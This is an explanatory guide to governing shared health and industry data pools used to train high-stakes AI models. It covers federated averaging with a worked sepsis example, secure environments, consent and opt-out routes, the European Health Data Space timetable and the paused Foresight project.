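# Governing shared health and industry data used to train high-stakes AI models

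## What shared data pools are and how they feed AI models

A shared data pool is data that several organisations make available for a common purpose, whether or not it is copied to one place. Hospitals, drug companies, banks and airlines all run such pools, and many now use the pooled records to train specialised AI models. They usually do this because no single member has enough examples of what it most needs the model to recognise.

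Rare tumours are the clearest example of why hospitals pool data. Glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, affects about 3 people in every 100,000. Surgeons and radiotherapists need to know exactly where the tumour ends on an MRI scan, and specialists take a long time to draw its edges by hand. A program can learn to draw them if it sees enough examples, but few hospitals can supply enough on their own. *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (Tang, Pitarch-Abaigar et al., 2026) describes a research contest to which 26 institutions contributed brain-tumour scans. Contributions ranged from 4 to 542 cases, and 19 of the 26 institutions sent fewer than 50.

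In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) addressed the shortage by joining 71 sites on six continents, with a total of 6,314 glioblastoma patients. Each hospital kept its own scans, trained a copy of the model on them and sent back only the updated model, a method known as federated learning. The starting model had been trained on 231 public cases. At hospitals that took no part in the training, the joint model scored 27% higher than the starting model at outlining the tumour core, the part that matters most to a surgeon.

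A newer project on anal cancer suggests how a hospital fares alone. Theophanous, Lønne and colleagues (2026), in *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, built models that rank patients by how long they are likely to survive. A model trained on one centre's 210 patients scored 0.60, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model trained on 1,428 patients from fourteen centres scored 0.72 on the same outside patients. However, the team tested only one centre on its own, and the gap was much narrower for control of the tumour at its original site (0.70 against 0.75), so the figures illustrate the problem but give only a rough idea of its size.

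### The people, the data and the model

The *data holder* is the organisation that has the original records, such as each of the 71 sites in the glioblastoma project. The European Union's 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space also includes mortality registries and makers of wellness apps in its definition of holders. The *data user* is the person or organisation with permission to analyse the pool or train a model on it, such as a university laboratory that wants to build a tumour detector. A hospital that contributes scans and helps train the model is both a holder and a user.

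The *steward* is the body that runs the pool, decides who gets access and enforces the rules. In the European scheme, this will be a public authority in each country that rules on applications, prepares the records and can revoke a user's permit. In other documents, the word can mean a job rather than a body. NORC's *Governance Considerations for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (2026), written for the US health department, lists "data stewards" as one role alongside a governance committee and data custodians.

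*Training data* is the set of examples a model learns from. For the tumour detector, each example is a patient's scans with a specialist's outline of the tumour. *Model parameters* are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The anal cancer model has few enough to read one by one. For example, one of them lowers the estimated risk of death at any moment by about a third for women compared with men. A neural network that outlines tumours usually has millions of parameters, and none of them means much by itself.

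During training, the model draws an outline on a scan, and the training software measures how far it departs from the specialist's outline and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to shrink the gap. It does this repeatedly across all the scans. No step checks the specialist's outline, so if one hospital has labelled its scans badly, the model is trained to match the bad labels, and those errors can end up in a tool that other hospitals use.

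*Test data* is the set of examples that the steward keeps out of training to measure how the model performs on cases it hasn't seen. Pati and colleagues set aside a fifth of each site's cases to track the model's progress and choose between versions, and they kept six whole sites out of training. Keeping whole sites out is a harder test, and a more realistic one for a model that will be used at other hospitals. Models of this kind perform worse in hospitals whose scanners and patients differ from those in the training data, according to *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*.

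*Pseudonymised data* carries a code in place of the name, and somebody keeps a list that can be used to reverse the change. For example, a hospital might replace patient numbers with random codes before sending scans to a pool. *Anonymous data* no longer relates to anyone identifiable. A table showing how many patients in each ten-year age band were alive after three years would normally qualify if the groups are large enough.

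Under draft guidelines published in July 2026 by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, whether data is personal or anonymous depends on who has it and what they can realistically do with it. The law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same dataset can therefore be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. Coded scans might be personal data in the hospital that has the list matching codes to patients, but anonymous in the hands of a company with no realistic way to get that list. A steward who takes this approach has to reassess whether a dataset is anonymous for each new recipient.

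*Provenance* is the record of who collected data, when, where, why and how, and what anyone has done to it since. The contest that Tang and colleagues describe shows why it matters. Its scans are labelled "glioma" or "meningioma", two kinds of brain tumour. Most of the glioma labels are based on a tissue examination, but those from a sub-Saharan African cohort are based on the scan alone. Also, 18 of the 26 hospitals sent only one of the two tumour types. A model could therefore score well by recognising the hospital's scanner instead of the tumour, and checking for that requires knowing which hospital each scan came from. The organisers attach an institution code to every training case for this sort of reason, and they describe the datasets in a shared machine-readable format so that others can find them and tell versions apart.

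### Why holders share, and where the data stays

Data pools differ in why the holders share, which may be because a law obliges them or because they agreed to, and in where the data sits. These vary independently, but discussions of data pools often confuse them. A steward who does so will make predictable mistakes, such as assuming that data which never leaves a hospital needs no permission. In the anal cancer project, no patient record left its centre, but every centre still had to obtain approval from an ethics committee or its equivalent.

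In a *mandated pool*, the law requires data holders to contribute. Under the European Health Data Space, for example, holders must supply the records covered by a permit once an access body has issued it, and permits can allow the records to be used to train and test algorithms. In a *voluntary pool*, or consortium, members contribute by agreement. The European regulation does not interfere with such agreements, so a hospital may be required to supply records to the mandated pool and also choose to use them in a voluntary one.

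Persuading organisations to contribute is often the hardest part of building a voluntary pool. *Stances toward data governance*, by Gubser, Schulte-Althoff and colleagues, follows four German projects that set out to build shared nursing-care data for AI. Drawing on earlier research, it reports that organisations hold back because they fear losing a competitive advantage, having their data misused or misinterpreted, and being held liable. The benefit may also come years later and go to someone else. A neutral intermediary can ease some of these concerns. EU law already recognises data intermediaries, which connect data holders with users and, as WIPO's *Health data governance and standards* explains, may not use the data for their own purposes.

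The steward can gather one copy of all the data in one place. It can put the data in a *secure processing environment*, a controlled computer system where approved users work on the records but cannot take individual ones out. Or it can leave each holder's records on that holder's own system and send the model there. A legal mandate does not determine where the data are kept. The European scheme relies on secure environments, but a country may let a trusted holder run the environment itself, so the data need not go to a central body. Projects also mix arrangements. Pati and colleagues never moved their training data, but they made a central copy of 332 cases from hospitals that took no part in training, to make testing easier.

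| Pool | What it brings together | Why holders share | Where the data stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Health Data Space | Health records across the EU, most categories from 2029 | Legal duty | Secure environments run by national bodies or trusted holders |
| NHS England's research environment | Pseudonymised health records from England | Mainly legal duty | One secure environment |
| UK Biobank | Genetic, imaging and health data on about 500,000 volunteers | Volunteers' consent | Central collection, with a cloud platform for researchers |
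| MELLODDY (2019–2022) | Ten drug companies' results from testing chemical compounds | Agreement | Each company's own system |
| AI Structural Biology network | Drug companies' 3D structures of proteins with drug molecules attached | Agreement | Each company's own system |
| Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (set up 2020) | Payment data from five Dutch banks, to spot money laundering | Agreement | Central copy, pseudonymised |
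| Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (US) | Airlines' flight data and crews' safety reports | Agreement | System run by MITRE, a non-profit |

UK Biobank fits the scheme least well, because its founding agreement is with half a million individuals rather than a set of organisations. In the two drug-industry pools, each company kept its data on its own systems, as one would expect of direct competitors. The Dutch banks also compete, but they chose to hold a central copy.

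### What makes a pool high-stakes

A model is high-stakes when its errors can injure people or cause serious loss. This depends on how the model is used, not on the data used to train it. A pool of hospital scans could train a model that predicts how busy the scanners will be next week, where a mistake might waste someone's afternoon. The same pool could train a model that shows a radiotherapist where a child's kidneys are, where a mistake could expose them to harmful radiation.

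Half of Europe's children's cancer centres give radiotherapy to fewer than 25 children a year, so hospitals in Utrecht and Heidelberg trained a shared model on CT scans to outline the organs that treatment should spare (Ding, Knoll and colleagues, 2026, *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation*). Its average accuracy was slightly better than that of either hospital's own model, but the average doesn't show that the shared model missed the left kidney entirely in three scans from two children and labelled it as bowel. One child's kidney lay unusually low, near the hip, and the other child's was very small. The team was testing on past scans, so the error reached no patient. In a clinic, a doctor who trusted the outline could have planned the beam without protecting that kidney.

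Four properties of a pool largely decide whether errors like this get in, and whether anyone finds them:

- Quality is how well the data suits its intended use. It is always relative to a purpose: billing codes may be perfectly good for tracking costs and poor for teaching a model to diagnose.
- Provenance, the documented origin, tells a steward what a label rests on and which records to suspect when one contributor turns out to have made a mistake.
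- Auditability is the ability of an outsider to establish afterwards which records went into which model, who had access and who approved it. The European Union requires secure environments to keep access logs for at least a year, which looks like a low floor beside permits that can run for ten.
- Misuse risk is the chance that somebody uses the data, or a model trained on it, for a purpose the rules forbid. An insurer that set premiums with pooled health records would be an example, and the European regulation bans it outright.

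Improving one of these can worsen another. The glioblastoma hospitals kept their scans on site, which lowered the risk of misuse because there was no central store to steal or repurpose. But it also meant that no one could compare all the scans directly. During training, Pati and colleagues caught the labelling errors that were bad enough to lower the joint model's overall score. They found subtler errors only after training, when they looked for hospitals with unusually low scores. One hospital, known as Site 48, had outlined tumours wrongly, though this did no visible damage to the joint model.

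Theophanous and colleagues found that leaving records at each centre helped with data quality, because local staff could easily review doubtful cases. But a steward who leaves the data there loses the comparison between sites and has to arrange another way to make it.

### The order of the steward's tasks

Much of the work depends on earlier decisions, so the order matters.

1. Decide where the data stays. This fixes which later checks are possible and who has to carry them out.
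2. Establish the right to train on it, under a law, a contract or the patients' consent.
3. Check the quality and origin of each contribution before admitting it.
4. Look for duplicates, leaked test cases and records that an AI wrote. A patient who appears at two hospitals can end up in both the training and the test data, and the model will then look better than it is.
5. Defend against poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants or alters records to make the model misbehave.
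6. Limit what the trained model can reveal about individual people or trade secrets.
7. Measure what pooling added, site by site as well as on average.
8. Keep a trail from records to model versions, and use it when a patient or a member withdraws data.
9. Prevent misuse of both the data and the finished model.
10. Divide ownership, costs and liability among the members. This comes last because it matters most once a model is in use and something has failed, but the members need to sign the terms before any training starts.

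## Deciding where the data stays: central copy, secure environment or federated training

To compare a central copy, a secure processing environment and federated training, suppose three hospitals with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 patient records want a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the model's inputs is lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood during severe infections.

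### The three arrangements

With a central copy, all 10,000 records move to one host, such as one of the hospitals or a cloud company. The host and any researcher it authorises can see everything. This is the best arrangement for checking data. If one hospital's lactate readings run nine times higher than the others', an analyst can spot it in minutes and ask whether its laboratory uses a different unit. It also costs the contributors little because the host does the storage and computing, as Scheibner, Raisaro and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revolutionizing Medical Data Sharing Using Advanced Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*.

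With a central copy, every member has to trust one host, and a single break-in could expose all the patients' data. Some transfers are also unlawful. Scheibner and colleagues give the example of the International Cancer Genome Consortium, which could not set up an international cloud for one of its projects because American and European privacy laws conflicted. If researchers can download their own copies, little except a contract stops them from passing the data on.

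With a secure processing environment, the records usually still move, but only into the environment. Researchers log in, train the model there and ask the steward to release the results. They can compare records across hospitals almost as freely as with a central copy. The environment's administrators may also be able to see the records. Health-RI's *Vereisten van beveilige verwerkingsomgevingen*, a Dutch list of draft European requirements, absolutely bans access by unauthorised users but says only that service administrators "should not" have access.

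The steward of a secure environment pays for the computers, the security staff and the people who check what leaves. Those checks are harder for a trained model than for a table of averages, because a model can contain traces of individual records that no reader would notice. The typical failure is that an approved user takes out more than the rules allow, as has happened at UK Biobank. If the environment has too little computing power to train the model, its users will soon ask for a copy of the data.

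Under federated training, only the model and its updates move between the hospitals and the steward. The steward sees the updates that each hospital returns, unless the members add encryption that reveals only their total. Each hospital can inspect its own records, but nobody can inspect all 10,000 records together.

Hospitals bear much of the cost of federated training. Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, warn that the host institution pays for training jobs sent by outsiders, so an unlimited queue of jobs could become a financial attack on it. Training can also be slow, because if the steward waits for every site before averaging, the slowest site determines the speed. *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, a 2026 review, cites a melanoma project whose experiments took several days, partly because some sites had much weaker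 computers than others.

### One round of federated averaging

Most federated projects start from a method called federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and designed it for phones. One round among hospitals goes like this:

1. The steward sends the current model to every hospital.
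2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records for an agreed number of passes.
3. Each hospital sends back the changed parameters and the number of records it used.
4. The steward averages the returned values, giving each hospital a weight in proportion to its records. The result is the new shared model.

The steward then starts another round with the new model and stops when further rounds no longer improve it. For any one parameter, step 4 is:

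new value = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ) ÷ n

Here w₁ is the value the first hospital returned, n₁ is its number of records, k is the number of hospitals and n is the total number of records.

Suppose that one parameter sets how strongly a one-unit rise in lactate pushes up the estimated risk of sepsis. The hospitals return 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, from largest to smallest:

(6,000 × 0.9 + 3,000 × 0.6 + 1,000 × 0.1) ÷ 10,000 = 0.73

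The steward's software does the same for every other parameter in the model.

Averaging two trained models often doesn't produce a good one. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of models to recognise handwritten digits, each on a different 600 examples. When the two models started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, the average did much better than either model on the full set of training examples. This is why all the hospitals receive the same model at the start of every round.

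### The smallest hospital

The smallest hospital returned a value of 0.1 and received the weighted average, 0.73. The two larger hospitals would have averaged 0.80 without it, but its records carry only a tenth of the weight, so it lowered the result only slightly. The next round starts from 0.73, and the larger hospitals' updates will raise the value again.

Whether this matters depends on why the hospital returned 0.1. For example, if it is a specialist liver centre, where many patients have raised lactate for reasons unrelated to infection, the low value is right for its patients. The shared model would then react to lactate about seven times as strongly as it should there, and doctors would see many false alarms.

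Or its laboratory could report lactate in milligrams per decilitre while the others use millimoles per litre. The number for the same blood sample would be about nine times larger, so a model fitted to those numbers would need a parameter about nine times smaller. Even if the hospital's patients were exactly like those at the largest hospital, it would return about 0.1 instead of 0.9. The error would cause false alarms at the small hospital and slightly weaken the model for everyone else.

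A steward who sees only the updates can't tell these two cases apart.

Personalised federated models are one way to handle the first case. The hospitals still train together, but each ends up with its own version of the model. In the simplest method, each hospital trains the finished shared model a little longer on its own records. Alternatively, the hospitals can share most of the model and each keep a few layers private. A third method blends the shared and local values. An equal blend would give the small hospital (0.73 + 0.1) ÷ 2, or about 0.42.

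How much to personalise is a matter of judgement. The small hospital joined because 1,000 records were too few, and the more its version depends on those records, the less it gains from joining. Each version also needs its own testing and approval. If the unit error is the real cause of the false alarms, personalisation hides it, because the small hospital's version adapts to the wrong unit and the alarms fade. Nobody then looks for the mistake, which is still lowering the shared value.

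Some evidence suggests that hospitals need more than plain federated averaging. *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, another 2026 review, describes it as the baseline method but notes that it performs worse when the sites' data differ. *Navigating real-world challenges*, a case study on analysing images of stained tissue, found that a federated model performed about as well as one trained on the same data in one place. The federated model also worked well across the different sites' data, but it did not necessarily beat each site's own model. A hospital that only wants a model for its own patients should therefore compare the shared model with its own before adopting it.

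### What stops federated projects in practice

For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people from May to September 2025 about federated projects that link organisations rather than phones. Ten worked for companies or groups that build federated platforms, seven were researchers and four came from organisations that hold data. Eleven of the 21 described systems already in use.

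Contracts came up in every interview. All the projects ran under legal agreements covering matters such as the training procedure, the data each member should supply, the use of the model and the penalties for breaking the rules. Each organisation's lawyers have to approve the terms, so a disagreement inside one hospital can delay all the others. *Anonymization, accountability, and access*, a separate interview study of federated health networks, describes a project where lawyers in different countries struggled to agree even within a closed consortium. They disagreed about how users would access the central computer and what its hosts would be responsible for, not about the hospitals' own systems.

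Trust was a second obstacle. Every deployed system had one trusted coordinator, and one financial firm's outside partners would deal only with the firm, not with each other. Members also worry about fairness, because those with the least data tend to gain the most from a shared model. According to Kuo and colleagues, federations therefore tend to form among organisations of similar size, so the hospital with 1,000 sepsis records might have trouble joining one.

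The members need a common data pipeline, with each site preparing its records in the same way. For example, one interviewee described a field that one organisation calls "address" and another calls "location". Agreeing on a name is easy, but an organisation may need a further round of approval before it can show the others a sample of its data or even its list of fields. Another interviewee said that many companies still keep data in Excel sheets.

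The last common obstacle was uncertainty about what privacy law requires. Rules differ between countries and sometimes between states or provinces. People inside the same organisation also disagree. Some like federated learning because it might offer a way around legal limits, and others resist it for the same reason.

Kuo and colleagues compared their interviewees' answers with the abstracts of the 200 most cited papers on the subject. The papers concentrate on technical problems, especially reducing the amount of data that sites send and coping with differences between sites. Few interviewees saw communication as a major problem. It was a major problem for the phones that McMahan and colleagues had in mind, which might upload at one megabyte per second or less, but a hospital has a better connection and may have only a few hundred relevant patients.

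The contrast is probably real but somewhat exaggerated. In each of six areas, the team compared the most frequent topic in the papers with the most frequent topic in the interviews, which tends to bring out differences. The interviewees also had experience with federated projects, so the study provides little evidence about organisations that never tried one. Few interviewees worried about differences in data harming the model, but the harm may not be rare. Kuo and colleagues note that outside simulations it is hard to tell whether such differences caused a poor result.

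### Advice published in 2026

Several groups published practical guidance in 2026, mostly about people and agreements more than algorithms. Ellrott and colleagues advise asking first whether federation will improve the model at all. If each hospital has seen a complication only once or twice, no site has enough cases to learn from, and averaging the models does not pool the cases. This matters because rare conditions are the usual reason to federate. The glioblastoma project succeeded with a rare cancer, but many of its sites had dozens of cases or more, so a rare subtype of such a cancer may need a central copy of the data.

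If federation does look worthwhile, they recommend talking to the IT and security teams at once, since those conversations can take the longest. Two sites should then practise on public or synthetic data with deliberate faults in it, such as missing values at only one site. Before real training begins, the members should fix the versions of the data and the model, and sign an agreement that covers:

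- each member's role under data protection law;
- who can use the code, the model and the descriptions of the data;
- what happens when a patient or an institution withdraws;
- how to report a problem and return to an earlier model.

Peltonen and Chomutare (2026), in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, describe a federated network of nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries, which ran from 2022 to 2025 and aimed to train language models on clinical notes. Firewall settings alone took weeks. Peltonen and Chomutare conclude that most of the budget for such a project should go to coordination, governance and helping the professions understand each other, though they give no figures. They count the collaboration as the success and report no results for the models. To include institutions with fewer resources, they propose tiers of membership, so that a small hospital can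 contribute data or expertise while a larger partner supplies what the hospital lacks.

*A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (Bottomly, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to decide how much scrutiny a project needs. Reviewers rate the data and the model separately as high or low risk. When both are high, the members must encrypt the model updates, add noise to them, or both. When both are low, the project gets a quick review. A sepsis score would be hard to rate because it has few parameters but directly affects patient care, so reviewers would have to use their judgement. The team presents the scheme as an illustration that has not yet been validated. Two of the team work for NVIDIA, whose federated software serves as the example.

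The available software may not do all of this. Süwer, Klemm and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net*, rated 14 federated systems against five requirements and found that none met them all. The systems were weakest at converting records to a common format and checking their quality, which five supported only in part and nine not at all. The ratings are not independent, because the team presents its own system, FL-Net, as meeting all five requirements. FL-Net's trial in ten hospitals is still to come.

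A sensible privacy safeguard in FL-Net can hide small groups of suitable patients. Before training, a researcher can ask each site how many suitable patients it has, but by default FL-Net reports any count below 100 as zero. Most institutions in the brain-tumour contest sent fewer than 50 cases, so a search for just those cases would have found nothing there. Sites can change the threshold, and a steward working on a rare disease would need to ask them to.

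### Does federation solve governance?

Federated training solves some of the governance problems of shared data. With no central store, one breach is very unlikely to affect all the personal data used in training, according to *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD). Each hospital also decides, project by project, whether its records can be used.

But the legal duties remain, and Jacquemin (2026), in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*, argues that federation spreads them among more parties. Under European law, whoever decides why and how to process personal data is responsible for it, wherever the data is held. If the three hospitals and the coordinator design the sepsis project together, they may all be jointly responsible, including for answering patients who ask how the project used their records. The hospitals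 need to agree who will answer these patients, a step they might overlook because no record leaves the building.

Inspection is the more serious problem. The AEPD points out that a steward cannot compare one source with another, check the training data as a whole or easily judge how credible each source is. It suggests partial substitutes, such as asking for summary statistics. If the three hospitals report average lactate readings of 3, 3 and 27, the steward can spot the unit error without moving any records. But this only catches mistakes that someone thinks to ask about. Average lactate readings would not show that doctors at one hospital had recorded the wrong diagnosis.

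The AEPD also describes judging a hospital's data by whether its update improves the shared model and by how closely the data resembles the other sites' data. Both methods would mark down the liver centre even though its records are accurate, because its update would make the model worse for the other two hospitals and its data would look unlike theirs. A steward who relied on these tests could exclude the patients the model most needs to learn about.

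Gorkhali and Shrestha (2026), in *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare*, make the more useful suggestion that every site report the model's performance on its own patients in every round. A good overall average can hide a site where the model is getting worse, so these reports would at least show that something is wrong at the small hospital. Someone there would still have to look at the records to find out why. Gorkhali and Shrestha draw on published research and have not tested their design in hospitals.

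The original design of federated learning suited phones better than hospitals in two ways. McMahan and colleagues thought it worked best when users label the data themselves, as they do when they type the next word in a message. In a hospital, a specialist makes the label and may get it wrong. McMahan and colleagues also advised discarding each update after use, and pointed out that the server didn't need to know who had sent it. This protects the privacy of a phone's owner, but a hospital pool needs to know which member sent each update to trace a fault.

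Peltonen and Chomutare argue that these difficulties are no reason to prefer a central copy, because central projects need just as much trust and may face worse gaps in governance. They have a point about trust, since hospitals that won't sign a federated agreement are unlikely to hand over their records. But a central copy is clearly better for inspecting the data. *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics*, a review that favours federation, accepts that federation makes problems in the data harder to explore and fix, but judges that its benefits may outweigh this. That depends on how likely the data is to contain errors that only a comparison between hospitals would reveal.

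### Choosing an arrangement

The law may decide where the data stays by forbidding a transfer. If it doesn't, the most important factor is how much inspection the data needs, because buying computers later is easier than making up for never having seen the data. New pools with unfamiliar labels need the most inspection.

A pool can also combine these arrangements, as the glioblastoma project did for testing. Where the law allows, the steward could place a sample of each hospital's records in a secure environment so that one person can compare them before federated training begins. In the three-hospital example, even 50 records from each hospital would probably have exposed the unit error.

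| | Central copy | Secure environment | Federated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Anonymous or low-risk data that holders may lawfully hand over | Patient records that holders may send to one trusted host | Records that the law or commercial rivalry keeps on site |
| Number of holders | Any number, if each agrees to the transfer | Any number, including small holders without technical staff | Two to begin with; each new holder adds work for everyone |
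| Need for inspection | High: staff and auditors must compare records across holders | High, but approved people can do it inside the system | Lower: local checks and summary statistics are enough |
| Computing capacity | The host has it; holders need little | The host has it, and staff to check what leaves | Every holder has it, and staff to run and repair the training |

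## Establishing the right to train: mandates, consent and opt-outs

A hospital that may lawfully keep a patient's records does not automatically have the right to train a model on them. It collected the records to treat the patient, and training is a new purpose. The three hospitals that want a sepsis model therefore need permission for the training itself, even if every record stays on site.

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who uses health records needs both a general legal basis, such as consent or a task in the public interest, and an exception to the ban on processing health data, such as the one for scientific research with safeguards. The consent form that an ethics committee may require is separate from both. A study can ask patients to sign a form for ethical reasons and still rely on the public interest as its legal basis. A badly worded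 form would then be an ethical problem, but the study might still be lawful. A steward who writes "we have consent" in a contract should know which kind of consent that means.

### Five routes to permission

With individual consent, each patient agrees to a particular project. Under European law the agreement must be informed, specific and freely given, and the patient can withdraw it at any time, so the steward has to keep a record of who agreed to what. A strong argument for this route is that it is the only one where patients themselves decide. But people who respond differ from those who don't, and a hospital can't ask patients who have died or moved away. UK Biobank wrote to about nine million people to recruit its half a million volunteers, who were healthier on average than the population they came from.

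Broad consent covers a whole field, such as health research, under the rules of a named steward. It suits model training because nobody can list in advance every model that researchers will want to build. Because participants no longer decide on each use, the steward has to provide oversight in their place. It should also expect its consent forms to be examined. In *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*, a paper for NHS England's board, Gray (2026) reports that the agency audited the consent processes of UK Biobank and two other large English studies in 2025 and found them satisfactory. The weakness of broad consent is that people who signed years ago may never have heard of generative AI, so the steward has to guess what they would accept, and it has an interest in assuming they would accept more.

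Under a legal mandate with an opt-out, everyone's records are available unless they object. This requires a statute, an opt-out that people can find and use, and enough publicity that people know they have a choice. It comes closer than any other route to covering a whole population, which helps most with rare conditions and small groups. But not opting out is poor evidence of agreement, because many people who haven't opted out have probably never heard that they could.

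The research exemption allows researchers to reuse existing records without asking each patient, usually with an ethics committee's approval and limits on what they can see. In the United States, for example, a committee can waive consent when the research carries minimal risk and could not practicably go ahead otherwise. This is often the only realistic way to use old records. The objection is that the boundary of "research" is unclear. A company can use patients' records to build a model as a research project, then sell the model three years later.

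De-identification removes names and other identifying details in the hope that privacy law will no longer apply. American health-privacy rules offer a simple version, under which a hospital that removes 18 listed types of identifier can generally share the rest. The European test for anonymity is harder to meet. The best argument for de-identification is that it also protects patients when other safeguards fail, since a thief gets records without names. But the detail that makes records useful also makes them recognisable. A list of dated diagnoses and operations may fit only one person in the country, and a model that predicts what happens next needs that sequence.

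Records described as "de-identified" may still be personal data. medConfidential, a British group that campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, argues in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that this was true of the records behind one large English model. If the group is right, using those records still requires one of the other routes. A steward should therefore treat de-identification as a safeguard to add to another route, unless a specialist has confirmed that the data is anonymous in the hands of the particular recipient.

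### One application under the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space combines several of these routes. Holders have a legal duty to supply records, patients can opt out, and users see anonymous or pseudonymised data for listed purposes only. Suppose that a small company wants to train the sepsis model on records from hospitals in France and Spain. Under the European Union's regulation, its application would go like this:

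1. The company looks in the public catalogue of datasets. Hospitals must describe what they hold and check the description at least once a year.
2. It sends one application, which the system forwards to both countries. The company names everyone who will see the data, explains the expected benefit and lists the computing tools it needs. If it wants pseudonymised rather than anonymous records, it has to justify that.
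3. Each country's health data access body, the public authority in charge, decides for its own records within three months, or six if the case is complicated. One body may recognise the other's permit but doesn't have to.
4. Once the permit exists, the hospitals have three months to supply the data, and the access body can allow three more. It can fine a hospital for each day of delay.
5. The access body has two months to put the data into a secure environment, where the company trains its model.
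6. The company may take out only non-personal data, after staff have checked it. It must publish its results within 18 months of finishing.

If everyone keeps to the standard periods, the company waits up to eight months after submitting a complete application before it can see the records. With both extensions, it waits up to fourteen months. The access body can also set a longer period for the last stage, so a cautious company would plan for more than a year.

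The permitted purposes include training, testing and evaluating algorithms, but only within scientific research that contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of care. Needing data to build an AI system would not be enough. The company also has to show its own legal basis under the GDPR, because the hospitals' duty to supply the records doesn't provide one. Applicants could easily miss this requirement because the scheme looks like a complete permission. The company is also legally responsible for what it does with the records in the secure environment, even though a public body runs the computers.

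The regulation has no special rule on when a trained model counts as non-personal data, so the company could spend a year training a model and then find that the staff who check downloads won't release it. The company should agree with the access body in advance, preferably before paying any fees, on what evidence would satisfy those staff.

Drug companies and device makers can't refuse to supply data merely because it contains trade secrets. They must tell the access body which parts are sensitive and why, and the body decides how to protect them. It can require the data user to sign a contract with the company. If a serious risk to the secrets remains, the body must refuse access. Because the company doesn't make the final decision, a drug company might prefer a voluntary pool where it can negotiate.

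The duty doesn't apply to data holders who are individuals or microenterprises, broadly businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover of up to €2 million. A family doctor who works alone or in a very small practice could therefore be exempt. National governments can remove the exemption, and the company would need to check whether France and Spain have done so. If they haven't, its model might learn about sepsis almost entirely from patients who reached a hospital.

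Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can later reverse the decision. However, an opt-out affects only permits that an access body issues afterwards. A patient who opts out the week after a company gets its permit stays in the data for that project, and a permit can last ten years. A data holder whose records no longer identify anyone does not have to work out which ones belong to people who have opted out.

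Countries can also create exceptions to the opt-out. These may let a public body with a health mandate, or someone working for one, use opted-out records for purposes such as disease surveillance or research of important public interest, if it can't get equivalent data in time by other means. The sepsis company would not qualify if it were acting for itself. Because countries can set their own exceptions, the opt-out could stop slightly different uses in France and Spain, and patients need a clear explanation of which ones.

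### When the European rules start

The rules on research use apply from 26 March 2029. For five categories of data, they apply from 26 March 2031: genetic data, other molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts and surveys, and data on the social, environmental and behavioural causes of ill health. If the sepsis company applied on 26 March 2029, it would receive the records sometime between about November 2029 and May 2030, based on the periods above.

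By 26 March 2027, each country must tell the Commission which access bodies it has chosen. Also by that date, the Commission must adopt detailed rules, known as implementing acts, on application forms, secure environments, dataset descriptions and HealthData@EU, the network that will connect the national bodies.

In late 2026 the rules for research use were still being drafted. *EU-Kommission*, a notice on the German website for researchers forschungsdaten.info, reports that the Commission had asked for comments on its draft technical requirements for HealthData@EU. The Dutch list of requirements for secure environments, described earlier, also summarises drafts.

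The Commission moved faster on the half of the scheme that concerns patients' own treatment. In September 2026 it approved rules on digital identity for people whose records cross a border, and in November it set out how countries exchange clinical data. Redacción Médica's *Un paso más hacia la historia clínica única* (2026) describes the November rules as letting citizens see and download their own information. These rules do not give researchers access to the data, though headlines about "sharing health data" make the two halves easy to confuse.

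Later legislation does not appear to have moved the start date. *Europa aprueba el uso de la identidad digital para unificar los historiales* (Redacción Médica, 2026) reports that the September rules become binding on 26 March 2029, so the Commission was still working to the original timetable that autumn. Until 2029, a pool has to rely on national law, consent or the research exemption to train on European patients' records.

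### Foresight

A case in England shows how a mandate can go wrong. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government directed the NHS to collect coded data from general practitioner (GP) records for pandemic purposes. Researchers could use the data only for COVID-19 research. CVD-COVID-UK, a group of universities and health bodies, obtained access under an agreement with the NHS, and one of its projects was an AI model called Foresight.

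Foresight is an AI model that predicts a patient's next medical events from their past ones. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, its training data covers about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and vaccinations, from November 2018 to December 2023. Researchers from University College London and King's College London trained it inside NHS England's secure environment. Amazon and the software company Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the data or the model.

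The researchers and the NHS publicised the project in May 2025. GPs' representatives then objected that nobody had told them about it. According to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), David Wrigley of the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, said they had not known that an AI model was learning from records gathered for pandemic research. The union and the Royal College of GPs, through their joint committee on IT, asked NHS England to stop the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator. In early June NHS England paused the project while its data protection officer carried out a review.

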